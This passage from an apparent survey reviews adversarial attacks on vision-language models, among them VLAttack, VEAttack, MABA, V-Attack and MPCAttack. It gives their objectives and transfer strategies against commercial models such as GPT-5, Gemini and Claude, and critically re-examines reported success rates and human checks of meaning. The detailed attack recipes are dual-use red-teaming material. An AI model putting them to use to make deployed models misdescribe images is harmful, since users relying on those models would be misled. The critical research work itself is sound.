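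Universal patterns built on retrieval features do less harm to captioning. According to the paper, this is because retrieval depends on the overall similarity of image and text, whereas captioning needs fine visual detail and language generation. A pattern can disturb the overall similarity without hiding what is in the picture.

### From a public model to its fine-tuned versions

Developers often fine-tune a public pre-trained VLM on private data, which changes all of its weights but leaves most of its structure intact. An attacker may know which public model the target came from. In *VLATTACK*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) built attacks on the public model and tried them on the fine-tuned one.

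VLAttack is only partly a transfer attack. It takes its gradients from the public model, but it also submits altered inputs to the fine-tuned model and checks whether the answer has changed. The attacker needs to be able to query the fine-tuned model but doesn't need to see its weights or scores.

VLAttack starts with the image. Most feature attacks target one layer, but fine-tuning may alter that layer considerably, so VLAttack tries to disturb the features in every block of the model. With t for the question, PGD lowers

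L = Σ cos(Fᵢ(v), Fᵢ(v′)) + Σ cos(Fⱼ(v, t), Fⱼ(v′, t)),

where the first sum runs over all the feature vectors in all the blocks of the image encoder, and the second over the image features in all the blocks of the part that combines image and text. When L is low, the altered image produces different features from the original at every depth. After 20 steps, the attacker queries the target and stops if the answer is wrong.

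If the answer is still right, the attacker goes back to the clean image and tries BERT-Attack on the text. VLAttack allows one replaced word and discards any altered question whose sentence embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.95 with the original's, a much stricter threshold than JMTFA's 0.5.

VLAttack changes both the image and the question only if no altered question works on its own. It ranks the failed questions by their similarity to the original and pairs the most similar one with the altered image. If that pair fails, it runs a few more steps on the image with the new question in place and queries the target again. It then moves to the next question, keeping the updated image, until a pair succeeds or the remaining 20 image steps run out. Many successful examples therefore contain a change to only one input.

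The next table gives success rates on 5,000 inputs per dataset, all of which the target model answered correctly before the attack. UniTAB and OFA produce all their answers as sequences, including box coordinates for grounding. The image budget is 16/255, except for grounding, where it is 4/255.

| Model and task | Image only | Text only | Co-Attack | VLAttack | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
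| ViLT, question answering | 65.20 | 17.24 | 35.13 | 78.05 | 71.2 |
| ViLT, visual reasoning | 52.17 | 32.18 | 42.04 | 66.65 | 67.6 |
| BLIP, question answering | 25.04 | 21.04 | 14.24 | 48.78 | 40.8 |
| BLIP, visual reasoning | 27.16 | 33.08 | 8.70 | 52.66 | 51.3 |
| UniTAB, question answering | 48.40 | 14.20 | 33.87 | 62.20 | 55.7 |
| UniTAB, grounding (RefCOCO) | 89.70 | 13.68 | 56.48 | 93.52 | 91.1 |
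| OFA, question answering | 54.05 | 10.22 | 51.16 | 78.82 | 58.7 |
| OFA, entailment | 29.19 | 10.51 | 18.66 | 41.78 | 36.6 |
| OFA, grounding (RefCOCO) | 40.82 | 13.15 | 32.04 | 56.62 | 48.6 |

Here the image perturbation usually accounts for most of the attack's success, the opposite of what happens in transfers between ALBEF and CLIP. The image perturbation budget for most tasks is eight times as large, the target is derived from the surrogate, and the similarity filter rules out many damaging word changes. Any of these could explain the reversal. The one exception in the table is visual reasoning on BLIP, where the text-only attack succeeds more often than the image attack.

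VLAttack tries the image and the text in turn before combining them, so its success rates should at least come close to the independence baseline. For visual reasoning, VLAttack is within 1.5 points of that baseline on both models, so the alternating search seems to add little. For question answering on OFA, it is 20 points above the baseline. Even if the image and text attacks never succeeded on the same question, together they would cover only 64.3% of the questions, while VLAttack reaches 78.82%. For at least 14% of the questions, then, VLAttack succeeds where both single attacks fail. The two changes may reinforce each other, or VLAttack may gain simply from trying many pairs and querying the target after each.

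Yin and colleagues tested whether extra queries alone account for the gain from VLAttack's alternating search. They replaced it with a simpler search that submits the same altered image with each altered question. This did better than stopping after the separate image and text attacks but worse than full VLAttack, so some of the gain comes from extra queries and the rest from updating the image for each question.

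A human check suggests that the reported success rates are too high. Yin and colleagues showed crowd workers 650 original image-question pairs with the answers ViLT gave after VLAttack, and took the majority view of three workers on each. The workers judged 287 answers (44%) definitely wrong and 307 (47%) definitely correct, whereas the automatic success rate for ViLT on this task is 78.05%.

The scoring probably accounts for most of the gap. The VQAv2 dataset has ten human answers per question, and Yin and colleagues' automatic measure accepts only the answer with the highest score. If that answer is "couch" and the attacked model says "sofa", the attack counts as a success even though "sofa" is also correct. An earlier image attack shows the same discrepancy. Its automatic success rate was 50.36%, but workers judged only 28% of the answers definitely wrong. VLAttack still does better in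 the workers' judgment, but it makes ViLT give a definitely wrong answer less than half the time.

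## Image attacks on large vision-language models and commercial services

A large vision-language model (LVLM) joins a vision encoder to a large language model that generates free text. A smaller component, the adapter, converts the encoder's patch vectors into vectors the language model can process alongside the words of the prompt. Most recent attacks on LVLMs change only the image. Those against commercial services are transfer attacks, because the attacker has to develop them on public models.

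### Why attackers leave the prompt alone

Someone who puts an altered picture on a web page can't control what users will ask about it, and in captioning the text is only an instruction such as "Describe this image". In the common design, the encoder processes the image without seeing the prompt, so it produces the same features whatever the question is. One altered image can therefore spoil the answers to many questions. Attacks that optimise the image through the whole model lose this advantage. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *VEAttack* that images optimised this way for captioning did little damage to question answering, and vice versa.

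The encoder is also the part an attacker is most likely to have, since many LVLMs use CLIP's encoder or a close relative of it. It is small as well. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models whose encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, making an altered image took about 100 seconds with the encoder alone, while optimising through the full model took more than 20 minutes and still failed.

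### Any wrong description or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's description no longer fits the picture. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular false description, for example calling a tank an ambulance. An untargeted attack can use the general objective for feature attacks, which moves the altered image's features away from the original's. A targeted attack moves them towards those of y, a picture of what the attacker wants the model to see. With e for the encoder and x′ for the altered image, it aims to

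minimise D(e(x′), e(y)).

Zini and colleagues used the mean squared difference for D and paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target photographs. Another language model then judged whether two one-sentence descriptions meant the same thing. The study's budgets were 0.05 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255 and 51/255. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 |
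|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.15 | 45.91 | 99.79 | 99.77 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 29.5 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 25.0 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 93.0 | 97.1 |

The untargeted attack nearly always succeeds, while the targeted attack fails more than half the time on every model. The gap is clearest on Phi-3.5-Vision, where the targeted attack succeeds 2% of the time. If the attack had made the encoder's output equal to that of the target photograph, the language model would have received the same input and should have described the target. So either the optimisation stopped well short of the target, or the model also uses features the attack didn't control.

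Quadrupling the budget changed little except for the targeted attack on Qwen2.5-VL. This may be because the altered images never reached the limit. The method Zini and colleagues name steps by the sign of the gradient, but their printed algorithm steps by the gradient itself, which can be tiny. They also give no rate for unaltered images or random noise, so it is unclear how often the judge would call two descriptions of the same picture different.

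### Disrupting the encoder's output

VEAttack, the untargeted attack of Mei and colleagues, needs neither the language model nor the correct answer. It lowers the cosine similarity between the patch vectors of the clean image, x, and those of the altered one:

minimise cos(e(x′), e(x)).

The features then have to pass through the adapter, which might in principle filter out the change. Mei and colleagues prove that a linear adapter can't do this completely. If W is the adapter's weight matrix and σ its smallest singular value (the least by which W can stretch a vector), then

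size of the change after the adapter ≥ σ × size of the change before it.

If σ is above zero, some of the change reaches the language model. The bound doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, and LLaVA-1.5, one of the tested models, uses a small non-linear network as its adapter.

The table gives averages over three models, OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, each tested with 100 steps of PGD. F1 combines precision and recall. The questions in POPE are about whether particular objects are in the picture.

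| Task and measure | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Relative drop at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30K captions, CIDEr | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA, accuracy | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2, accuracy | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| POPE, F1 | 79.0 | 51.9 | 49.0 | 38.0% |

Mei and colleagues highlight a 75.7% drop in question answering on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image. The drop on VQAv2 is 45.2%, and neither figure is an attack success rate.

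Mei and colleagues suggest that LVLMs rely less on the image when they answer questions than when they write captions. They measured average attention from the output to the image at 0.10 in captioning and 0.08 in question answering, a small difference, while attention to the instruction rose from 0.35 to 0.47. Lucky guesses on VQAv2's yes/no questions probably matter too.

The effectiveness of an attack depends heavily on which features it targets. On the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 4/255, attacking the patch vectors lowers the COCO score to 7.1, while attacking the class token lowers it only to 25.5. LLaVA's language model takes the patch vectors as input but not the class token, so an attack on the class token harms it only indirectly. Attacking both together lowers the score to 10.5, which is less effective than attacking the patch vectors alone.

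The choice of distance matters even more, since replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance leaves a score of 39.6. On VQAv2 at 4/255, Kullback-Leibler divergence leaves 33.2% accuracy and cosine similarity leaves 38.4%, which contradicts Mei and colleagues' claim that cosine similarity works best on every dataset and budget.

VEAttack also compares well with attacks that use the whole model. On COCO it lowers the 7B model's score to 5.5, compared with 13.1 for a standard full-access attack and 3.1 for an ensemble of such attacks, and it takes about an eighth of the ensemble's estimated time. However, its success depends on which encoder is used to make the images. Qwen-VL has a different encoder from ordinary CLIP, and images made on ordinary CLIP with a budget of 16/255 lower its score only from 138.5 to 131.4. Images made on a version of CLIP hardened against attacks lower it to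 102.8.

### Attacking the link between image and text features

The adapter is harder to imitate than the encoder because its output depends on the encoder before it and the language model after it. In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues try to build a stand-in for the adapter without access to the target. Their attack, MABA (Modality Alignment Breaking Attack), is untargeted and changes only the image.

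MABA starts from a simple objective, which is to lower the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of its correct caption. It adds two parts:

1. The first suppresses the features that distinguish one picture from another. As an image passes through a vision transformer, the patch vectors tend to become more alike, and much of the distinguishing detail lies in the parts that still vary between patches. MABA uses singular value decomposition, a way of splitting a matrix into its strongest patterns, to find the most distinctive of these features.
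2. The second trains a projector to capture how image and text embeddings depend on each other in the surrogate. The training maximises their mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The projector then serves as a substitute adapter, so that the attack can disturb the match between image and text as well as the encoder's output.

MABA lowers semantic measures of caption quality by 58.37% on average and question-answering accuracy by 31.63%. As with VEAttack, these figures are drops in performance, not success rates, and the drop is larger for captioning.

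MABA's designers argue that targeted tests underestimate how vulnerable LVLMs are, because choosing a target limits the directions in which the attacker can push the features. In one of their examples, a targeted attack changes "apple" in a description to "food", which is hardly an error. Results from Zini and colleagues support this argument for whole-image descriptions.

### Changing one object through the value features

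An attacker may want the model to describe a dog as a cat but everything else in the image correctly. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-Attack* that earlier attacks do this badly because they act on the encoder's final patch vectors. In an attention layer, each patch supplies a value vector, and the layer's output for a patch is a weighted average of all the patches' value vectors. The final vector for a patch on the dog therefore contains a good deal of information about the background, such as grass and sky, while the patch's value vector comes before that layer's averaging.

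They checked this with CLIP's encoder by comparing the patches with words. In one photograph, the highest cosine similarity between any patch and the word "dog" was 0.28 for value vectors and 0.22 for final patch vectors. For "horse", the figures were 0.33 and 0.25.

V-Attack takes the value vectors from the encoder's last attention layer and sharpens them with one more round of attention among themselves. It then finds the patches that match the source word, taking those whose similarity lies above the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. If similarities to "dog" run from 0.05 to 0.29, for example, it selects the patches above 0.17. For those patches only, and summed over the surrogate models, it changes the pixels to

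maximise Σᵢ [cos(vᵢ, target word) − cos(vᵢ, source word)].

The attack uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Without the step that finds the right patches, the score for questions put to the open model DeepseekVL falls from 0.636 to 0.463.

The attack success rates that Nie and colleagues report are average scores, not shares of successful attacks. A language model scores each answer 1 if the object has changed as intended, 0.5 if the change is partial and 0 if there is none. If the average is s, the share of full successes can be anywhere from 2s − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to s. The table gives the scores on commercial models for 300 COCO photographs.

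| Model | Score, captioning | Score, questions | Possible share of full successes, captioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.668 | 0.597 | 34–67% |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 7–53% |
| GPT-o3 | 0.589 | 0.378 | 18–59% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.453 | 0.440 | 0–45% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0–44% |
| Claude-4 | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0–26% |

On GPT-5, the attack might have fully replaced the object in half the captions or in almost none, with partial changes accounting for the rest of the score. GPT-4o picked the objects, wrote the questions and scored the answers, and it was also one of the targets.

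M-Attack, the best earlier method in the comparison, matches random crops of the altered image to a target picture using several CLIP models. V-Attack raises the average score over four models, including GPT-4o, from 0.450 to 0.567 in captioning and from 0.411 to 0.560 in question answering. The 36% improvement that Nie and colleagues claim is the relative gain in question answering; the gain in captioning is 26%. In a larger test on ImageNet photographs, halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered V-Attack's captioning score on DeepseekVL from 0.421 to 0.292.

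In the same experiments, the attack was much more successful when the surrogate and the target shared an encoder. When Nie and colleagues used LLaVA's own encoder as the only surrogate, the captioning score was 0.554 on LLaVA and 0.210 on DeepseekVL. On LLaVA, this single surrogate did better than the three other versions of CLIP combined.

### Matching several kinds of surrogate at once

For a closed model whose encoder is unknown, the attacker can try to satisfy several different models together. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, combine three types of surrogate: CLIP; InternVL3-1B, a small LVLM; and DINOv2, trained on images without any text. Their attack, MPCAttack, scales each model's features to the same length and joins them into one long vector z. With s₁ for the cosine similarity between the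 altered image and the target image, and s₂ for that between the altered image and the original, it minimises

L = −ln[ exp(s₁/τ) ÷ (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) ],

where τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. (The full version has another weight that balances attraction to the target against repulsion from the original.) The loss falls as the altered image becomes more like the target than like the original. Because all the features enter one loss, the surrogates have to agree on a direction, whereas earlier methods optimised against each surrogate separately and added up the results.

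A language model scores each attack by rating the similarity of two image descriptions from 0 to 1. A targeted attack succeeds if the altered image's description scores above 0.5 against the target's, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it scores below 0.5 against the original's. On Flickr30K, human captions replace the model-generated descriptions of the original and target images. The supplement to *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* adds a test with yes/no questions from the MME benchmark, which doesn't need a language model for scoring. The perturbation budget is 16/255 throughout, and the table gives success rates in per cent.

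| Test | Goal | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.0 | Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, descriptions | Targeted | 78.4 | 88.0 | 78.9 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, descriptions | Untargeted | 98.7 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 66.7 |
| Flickr30K, human captions | Targeted | 23.22 | 24.78 | 12.90 | 15.46 |
| Flickr30K, human captions | Untargeted | 61.84 | 54.50 | 38.00 | 65.22 |
| MME, yes/no questions | Targeted | 63.42 | 35.95 | 36.09 | 10.03 |
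| MME, yes/no questions | Untargeted | 48.88 | 45.02 | 37.62 | 64.08 |

The untargeted success rate for GPT-5 is 99.2% on ImageNet but 45.02% on yes/no questions. The correct answer to every question is "yes" for the original image, so an attack that had erased the original content should usually produce a "no". Some questions may have the same answer for both images, but the gap suggests that the model can still recover more of the original than it mentions in its one-sentence description.

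Li and colleagues attribute the lower rates on Flickr30K to each photograph having five captions from different perspectives, which a single description may not cover. This could explain the lower targeted rates but not the lower untargeted ones, because a description that fails to match the human captions would count as a success in an untargeted attack. Flickr30K photographs may be harder to attack, perhaps because they show busier scenes than ImageNet's.

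The untargeted success rates for Claude-3.5 look inflated. Chain of Attack, an older method in the same comparison, has a targeted success rate of only 0.1% on ImageNet against each of Claude-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Its untargeted rate on ImageNet is 7.4% for GPT-4o and 5.1% for GPT-5, but 36.1% for Claude-3.5, and Claude-3.5's rate on Flickr30K is 51.40%. Since the attack is so weak, the judge probably often rates Claude's descriptions as different even when the attack has done little. Scoring two descriptions of the same unaltered image would show how large this effect is.

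V-Attack and MPCAttack are much less successful at making Claude models give a chosen description than at making GPT models do so. The reason isn't clear, since nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's image encoder. The encoder could differ more from CLIP, or the service could process images in a way that weakens the perturbation.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest commercial model with a measured success rate in any of these studies. The supplement also shows descriptions by Claude-4.5-Sonnet that match the targets, but these are selected examples, with no success rate reported. None of the figures in this section comes from a model released in 2026, so they don't measure how vulnerable the leading services are now.

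### How the threshold moves the rate

Under the judge's instructions for MPCAttack, a score from 0.5 to 0.7 means that two descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or detail. A score from 0.3 to 0.5 means that they are "Related but not highly similar", with the same general theme. At a threshold of 0.3, a targeted attack can therefore count as successful even if the resulting description shares only a general theme with the intended one.

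If a judge scores five descriptions 0.1, 0.35, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for similarity to the target, the targeted attack has a success rate of 80% with a threshold of 0.3 and 40% with a threshold of 0.5. For an untargeted attack, which succeeds when similarity to the original is low, raising the threshold increases the success rate.

The highest targeted rate for a commercial model is 96%, on GPT-4o, which Huang, Luo and colleagues report in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (AAAI 2026) using the lower threshold. They also report 86% on Gemini-2.0. Their budget of 16/255 and source of clean images are the same as MPCAttack's. Two older attacks appear in both papers, which gives some idea of how much the scoring affects the rates.

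| Attack | GPT-4o, threshold 0.3 | GPT-4o, threshold 0.5 | Gemini-2.0, threshold 0.3 | Gemini-2.0, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 42 | 0.8 | 42 | 0.4 |
| M-Attack | 82 | 57.6 | 80 | 49.2 |

The tests differ in more than the threshold. Huang and colleagues take their targets from COCO captions and compare the model's description with the caption, while the tests at 0.5 use target photographs and compare against the model's own descriptions of them. The judge may differ too. Still, AnyAttack goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding four times in ten, a larger change than the gap between most competing methods. This evidence doesn't justify ranking the 96% above MPCAttack's 78.4%.

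The 96% may also be based on only 50 images. Huang and colleagues state that they used 200, which would allow success rates in steps of 0.5 percentage points, but every rate they publish is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 scored images. If so, 96% is 48 out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 99%, and the 14-point lead over M-Attack is a difference of seven images.

An attack can also count as a success even when the model's description reveals that something is wrong with the picture. In the MPCAttack examples, GPT-5 describes a skateboarder "with a double-exposed grassy overlay", and Huang and colleagues show a description of a luggage cart in front of an abstract background with faint architectural elements. Either description might make a reader suspect tampering, but the similarity score doesn't account for this.

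### Text as a guide for changing the image

Several of these attacks use text without altering the prompt. Huang and colleagues start with a sentence they want the model to produce and have an image generator draw it. The attacker can then alter the input image so that its embedding moves towards that of the sentence or that of the generated picture. The picture gives richer guidance, but it contains details the sentence doesn't mention, such as a particular background.

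Each option has its own gradient, and the two increasingly disagree. At the first step, they pointed in opposing directions (an angle of more than 90 degrees) for 15.5% of the images. By step 150 the share was 76.5%, and by the last step 83.5%. With g for the picture's gradient and h for the sentence's gradient, the method removes the part of g that opposes h whenever their dot product is negative:

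g′ = g − [(g · h) ÷ (h · h)] h.

It then takes a weighted average of g′ and h. For example, let h = (1, 0) and g = (−2, 3), with a weight of 0.7 on the picture. Averaging g and h directly with this weight gives (−1.1, 2.1), which moves away from the sentence. Removing the conflict first gives g′ = (0, 3), and the average becomes (0.3, 2.1), which moves slightly towards the sentence.

Attacks on GPT-4o succeed in 74% of cases when guided by the sentence alone and in 82% when guided by the picture alone. A plain average of the two kinds of guidance reaches 92%, and removing the conflict between them raises this to 96%, so most of the gain comes from using both. If the test used 50 images, the last four points would be two images, too few to establish that removing the conflict helps, although the similarity scores from CLIP's text encoders also improve.

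MPCAttack uses text in a similar way. It uses InternVL3 to describe the original and target images, then mixes the descriptions' CLIP embeddings with those of the images. Li and colleagues found that a mixture transferred better than image features alone. Text therefore helps an attacker find a better image change, much as Co-Attack's objective did in retrieval, but these results don't show whether changing the prompt would also help.

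### When the attacker changes both inputs

Attacks on LVLMs that change both inputs are rarer. The universal attack in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, called MMAS, learns one image pattern and one text perturbation for all inputs. The measure is the similarity between the model's answer and the sentence the attacker wants, here "I am sorry". The ablation on LLaVA, with pictures generated by DALL-E 3, gives these average similarities over four tasks:

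| Inputs and optimisation | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| Clean image and text | 0.424 |
| Text change only | 0.681 |
| Image change only | 0.693 |
| Both, without joint optimisation | 0.793 |
| Both, with joint optimisation | 0.872 |

Clean inputs already score 0.424, so the full attack's score of 0.872 doesn't mean that 87% of the attacks succeed. Over the clean score, the text change adds 0.257, the image change adds 0.269 and the full attack adds 0.448, which is less than the 0.526 that the two separate gains add up to. This could be because scores can't rise above 1. The independence baseline doesn't apply to these scores because they are averages.

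The image-only version in the ablation may be a weak baseline. TA-UAP, an existing universal attack that changes only the image, scores 0.822 on the same model and images. MMAS scores 0.050 higher, a gain that combines the effect of changing the text with everything else that differs in MMAS. On general questions, the ablated image attack scores below clean inputs (0.438 against 0.472), so its image pattern seems to work badly without the text change.

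For LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the full attack beats TA-UAP by exactly 0.050, and another image-only attack by exactly 0.080, on all four tasks in all three datasets. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce the same differences to three decimal places 24 times. Until someone explains or replicates these results, they are poor evidence of how much a second modality helps.

The text change in MMAS also differs from the word substitutions in retrieval attacks because it adds a small vector to the prompt's embedding and leaves the words unchanged. Users of a commercial service can't add such a vector. The paper nevertheless reports success rates of 41.3% on Gemini-2.0, 37.9% on GPT-4o and 49.6% on Claude-3.5 for examples made on LLaVA, without explaining how the text perturbation reached these services. If only the image perturbation reached them, these are image-only rates. The paper gives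 the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another.

CoGA, a grey-box attack (one that needs only the encoders' weights), does change actual words, but its combined rate on question answering exceeds the independence baseline on BLIP but not on ALBEF. The evidence for attacking both inputs therefore comes mostly from older and smaller models, while the high rates on LVLMs have come from changing the image alone.

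## Checks on whether the altered text keeps its meaning

Studies score an attacked model's response against the original label even when the attack has changed the meaning of the text, so some reported attack successes may be correct responses to the altered text.

### A correct answer that counts as a failure

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from film reviews. A reviewer writes that the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and the text-only model BERT classifies the review as positive. TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for their neighbours in a vector space, changes the ending to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT then classifies the review as negative. Most readers would probably do the same, but the attack counts as a success because the review is still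 labelled "positive".

Another example in the same paper shows a real failure by BERT. A reviewer advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" reverses BERT's answer without changing the advice.

The same ambiguity arises with pictures. Guan and colleagues illustrate JMTFA with a photograph in which the model's attention moves from some doors to parts of a car. This shift is a failure if the altered question is still about the doors, but attention to the car is correct if a substitution has turned it into a question about the car.

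If the altered text changes meaning, this can inflate text-only success rates directly and combined rates in part. It can't affect JMTFA's image-only rates, because the question stays the same. At the largest budgets on VQAv2, changing the question as well as the image adds 20 to 29 points to the image-only rates, and this gain depends on the altered words. The problem may be larger when retrieval attacks transfer between unlike models, where one replaced word accounts for most of the success.

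### How volunteers rated JMTFA's questions

Guan and colleagues asked five undergraduates, all native English speakers, to compare 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions. The volunteers scored meaning and grammar from 0 to 1. The table lists their average scores alongside an automatic measure of sentence similarity.

| Target model | Meaning, human score | Grammar, human score | Automatic similarity |
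|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| VisualBERT | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| VLE | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| ViLT | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that the altered questions are "largely indistinguishable from original questions", but these scores don't support that. They don't say whether the volunteers could give scores between 0 and 1. If every score was either 0 or 1, between 40% and 58% of the questions lost their meaning, depending on the model. If intermediate scores were allowed, at least 40% of the questions for each model still scored below 1 for meaning, because the share scoring 1 can't exceed the average score.

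The automatic measure is a poor substitute for the volunteers' ratings here. Questions altered to attack LXMERT have the highest automatic similarity but the lowest volunteer ratings for meaning.

Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that JMTFA occasionally produces "out-of-domain words" and that BERT's suggestions sometimes make a sentence unnatural. In their discussion of limitations, they write that people find the altered questions hard to distinguish from the originals "due to out-of-domain words". Such words should make altered questions easier to spot, so this may be a wording error.

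Replacing three words succeeds against LXMERT on 59.45% of VQAv2 inputs. If only 42% of those successes kept the question's meaning, the rate would fall to about 25%. For ViLT, the same calculation lowers the rate from 50.95% to about 31%. These rough figures aren't corrected success rates, because the ratings aren't matched to individual successes and a change of meaning doesn't always change the right answer. For example, "yes" can be the right answer to both "Is the dog asleep?" and "Is the cat asleep?"

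### What re-evaluations of text attacks found

Researchers in language processing have examined the problem much more closely. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning and grammar. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that an attack's changes preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older method, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

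They then tightened TextFooler's limits. The cosine similarity between the old and new word had to be at least 0.9, up from 0.5, and the similarity between the original and altered sentences had to be at least 0.98. They also rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. On the three datasets with human ratings, the average rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, close to the proposed minimum, but the attack rarely succeeded.

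Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested BERT-Attack in *BERT is Robust!*. JMTFA and most of the retrieval attacks use BERT-Attack's method to substitute words. Crowd workers saw each changed word in a short stretch of text and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. BERT-Attack's substitutions averaged 2.55, and only 7% scored above 5 ("Somewhat Agree").

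An attack that replaces several words keeps the meaning only if every substitution does. Let q be the share of substitutions that keep the meaning, and p(i) the share of successful attacks that replace i words. If the substitutions are independent,

share of successes that keep the meaning = Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

With q = 7%, the share is 7% for one replaced word, 0.5% for two and 0.03% for three. Using the number of words each attack replaced, Hauser and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of BERT-Attack's successful attacks preserved the text's meaning, compared with about 4% of TextFooler's.

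They also reran the attacks with a minimum similarity of 0.5 between the old and new word. The table combines both studies' results, with success rates against BERT in per cent. PWWS is the synonym attack among JMTFA's baselines.

| Attack and dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, IMDB reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| TextFooler, Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| TextFooler, short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
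| TextFooler, SNLI entailment | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| TextFooler, MNLI entailment | 95.1 | 14.8 |
| BERT-Attack, AG News | 79.43 | 20.72 |
| BERT-Attack, Yelp reviews | 93.47 | 49.53 |
| PWWS, AG News | 64.95 | 16.38 |
| PWWS, Yelp reviews | 92.23 | 33.26 |

The drop in success doesn't equal the share of attacks that changed the meaning, because a high threshold also excludes some good substitutions. Hauser and colleagues raise this objection to the limits of Morris and colleagues, but the limit they use themselves lets through some bad ones. TextFooler already required a word similarity of 0.5, yet only 24% of its substitutions scored above 5, so many of BERT-Attack's remaining successes under Hauser and colleagues' limit probably changed the meaning too.

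The wording of the question also affects ratings. Hauser and colleagues argue that people asked whether two long texts are "similar" will tend to agree if only a few words differ, so they highlighted the changed word for their raters. This may partly explain why their raters were so much harsher than JMTFA's volunteers, though JMTFA's extra filters and shorter texts could also have contributed.

People often notice the changes as well. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) covers nine word-substitution attacks and had 378 participants assess more than 3,000 original and altered texts. The participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered.

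None of these percentages applies directly to VLMs. TextFooler changes about 9 of the 39 words in an average AG News text, while attacks on VLMs usually change one to three words. Fewer changes leave fewer chances to alter the meaning, but each word carries more of the meaning in a short text. Yin and colleagues found that VQAv2 questions average 6.21 tokens and that phrases in RefCOCO, a grounding dataset, average only 3.57.

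### Few of BERT's suggestions are synonyms

The main source of the problem is the list of candidate words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, sorted the top 30 candidates for each attacked word using WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms by sense. When BERT could see the original word, an average list contained:

- 0.14 synonyms in the right sense
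- 0.58 synonyms in another sense
- 0.09 antonyms
- 1.19 other forms of the same word
- 27.99 words in none of these groups

When Chiang and Lee hid the original word, the average number of synonyms in the right sense fell to 0.08 per list. They associate BERT-Attack with hiding the word, although its designers describe leaving it visible. Most lists contain no true synonym whether the word is hidden or visible.

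WordNet is a strict standard. A more specific word such as "hound" can fit a picture of a dog without being a synonym of "dog", so the last group isn't entirely bad. But an attack chooses the most damaging candidate, which probably favours words that change the meaning.

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a sentence's meaning if the two words match only in a sense the sentence doesn't use. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in one sense, but "I highly urge it" doesn't work as praise for a film. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet without checking which sense the sentence uses. Of 26,600 substitutions it made on AG News, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in the wrong sense.

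### Recent checks on VLMs

Attacks on VLMs still use these substitutions. *MAA* (2025), which presents an attack on retrieval models, uses BERT-Attack to replace at most one word and calls the replacement "semantic-consistent".

A human check can also miss a change in meaning if people see the wrong text. The crowd workers who assessed VLAttack compared ViLT's answers with the original questions, not the altered ones. Yin and colleagues could therefore tell whether an answer was wrong for the original question, but not whether it was right for the altered one.

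In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) use a better test, in which people perform the model's task on the altered input. Their method, MoST, searches for combinations of ordinary changes, such as fog, blur, misspellings and synonyms, that make a model fail to locate objects. It isn't a feature attack. They tested four recent models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

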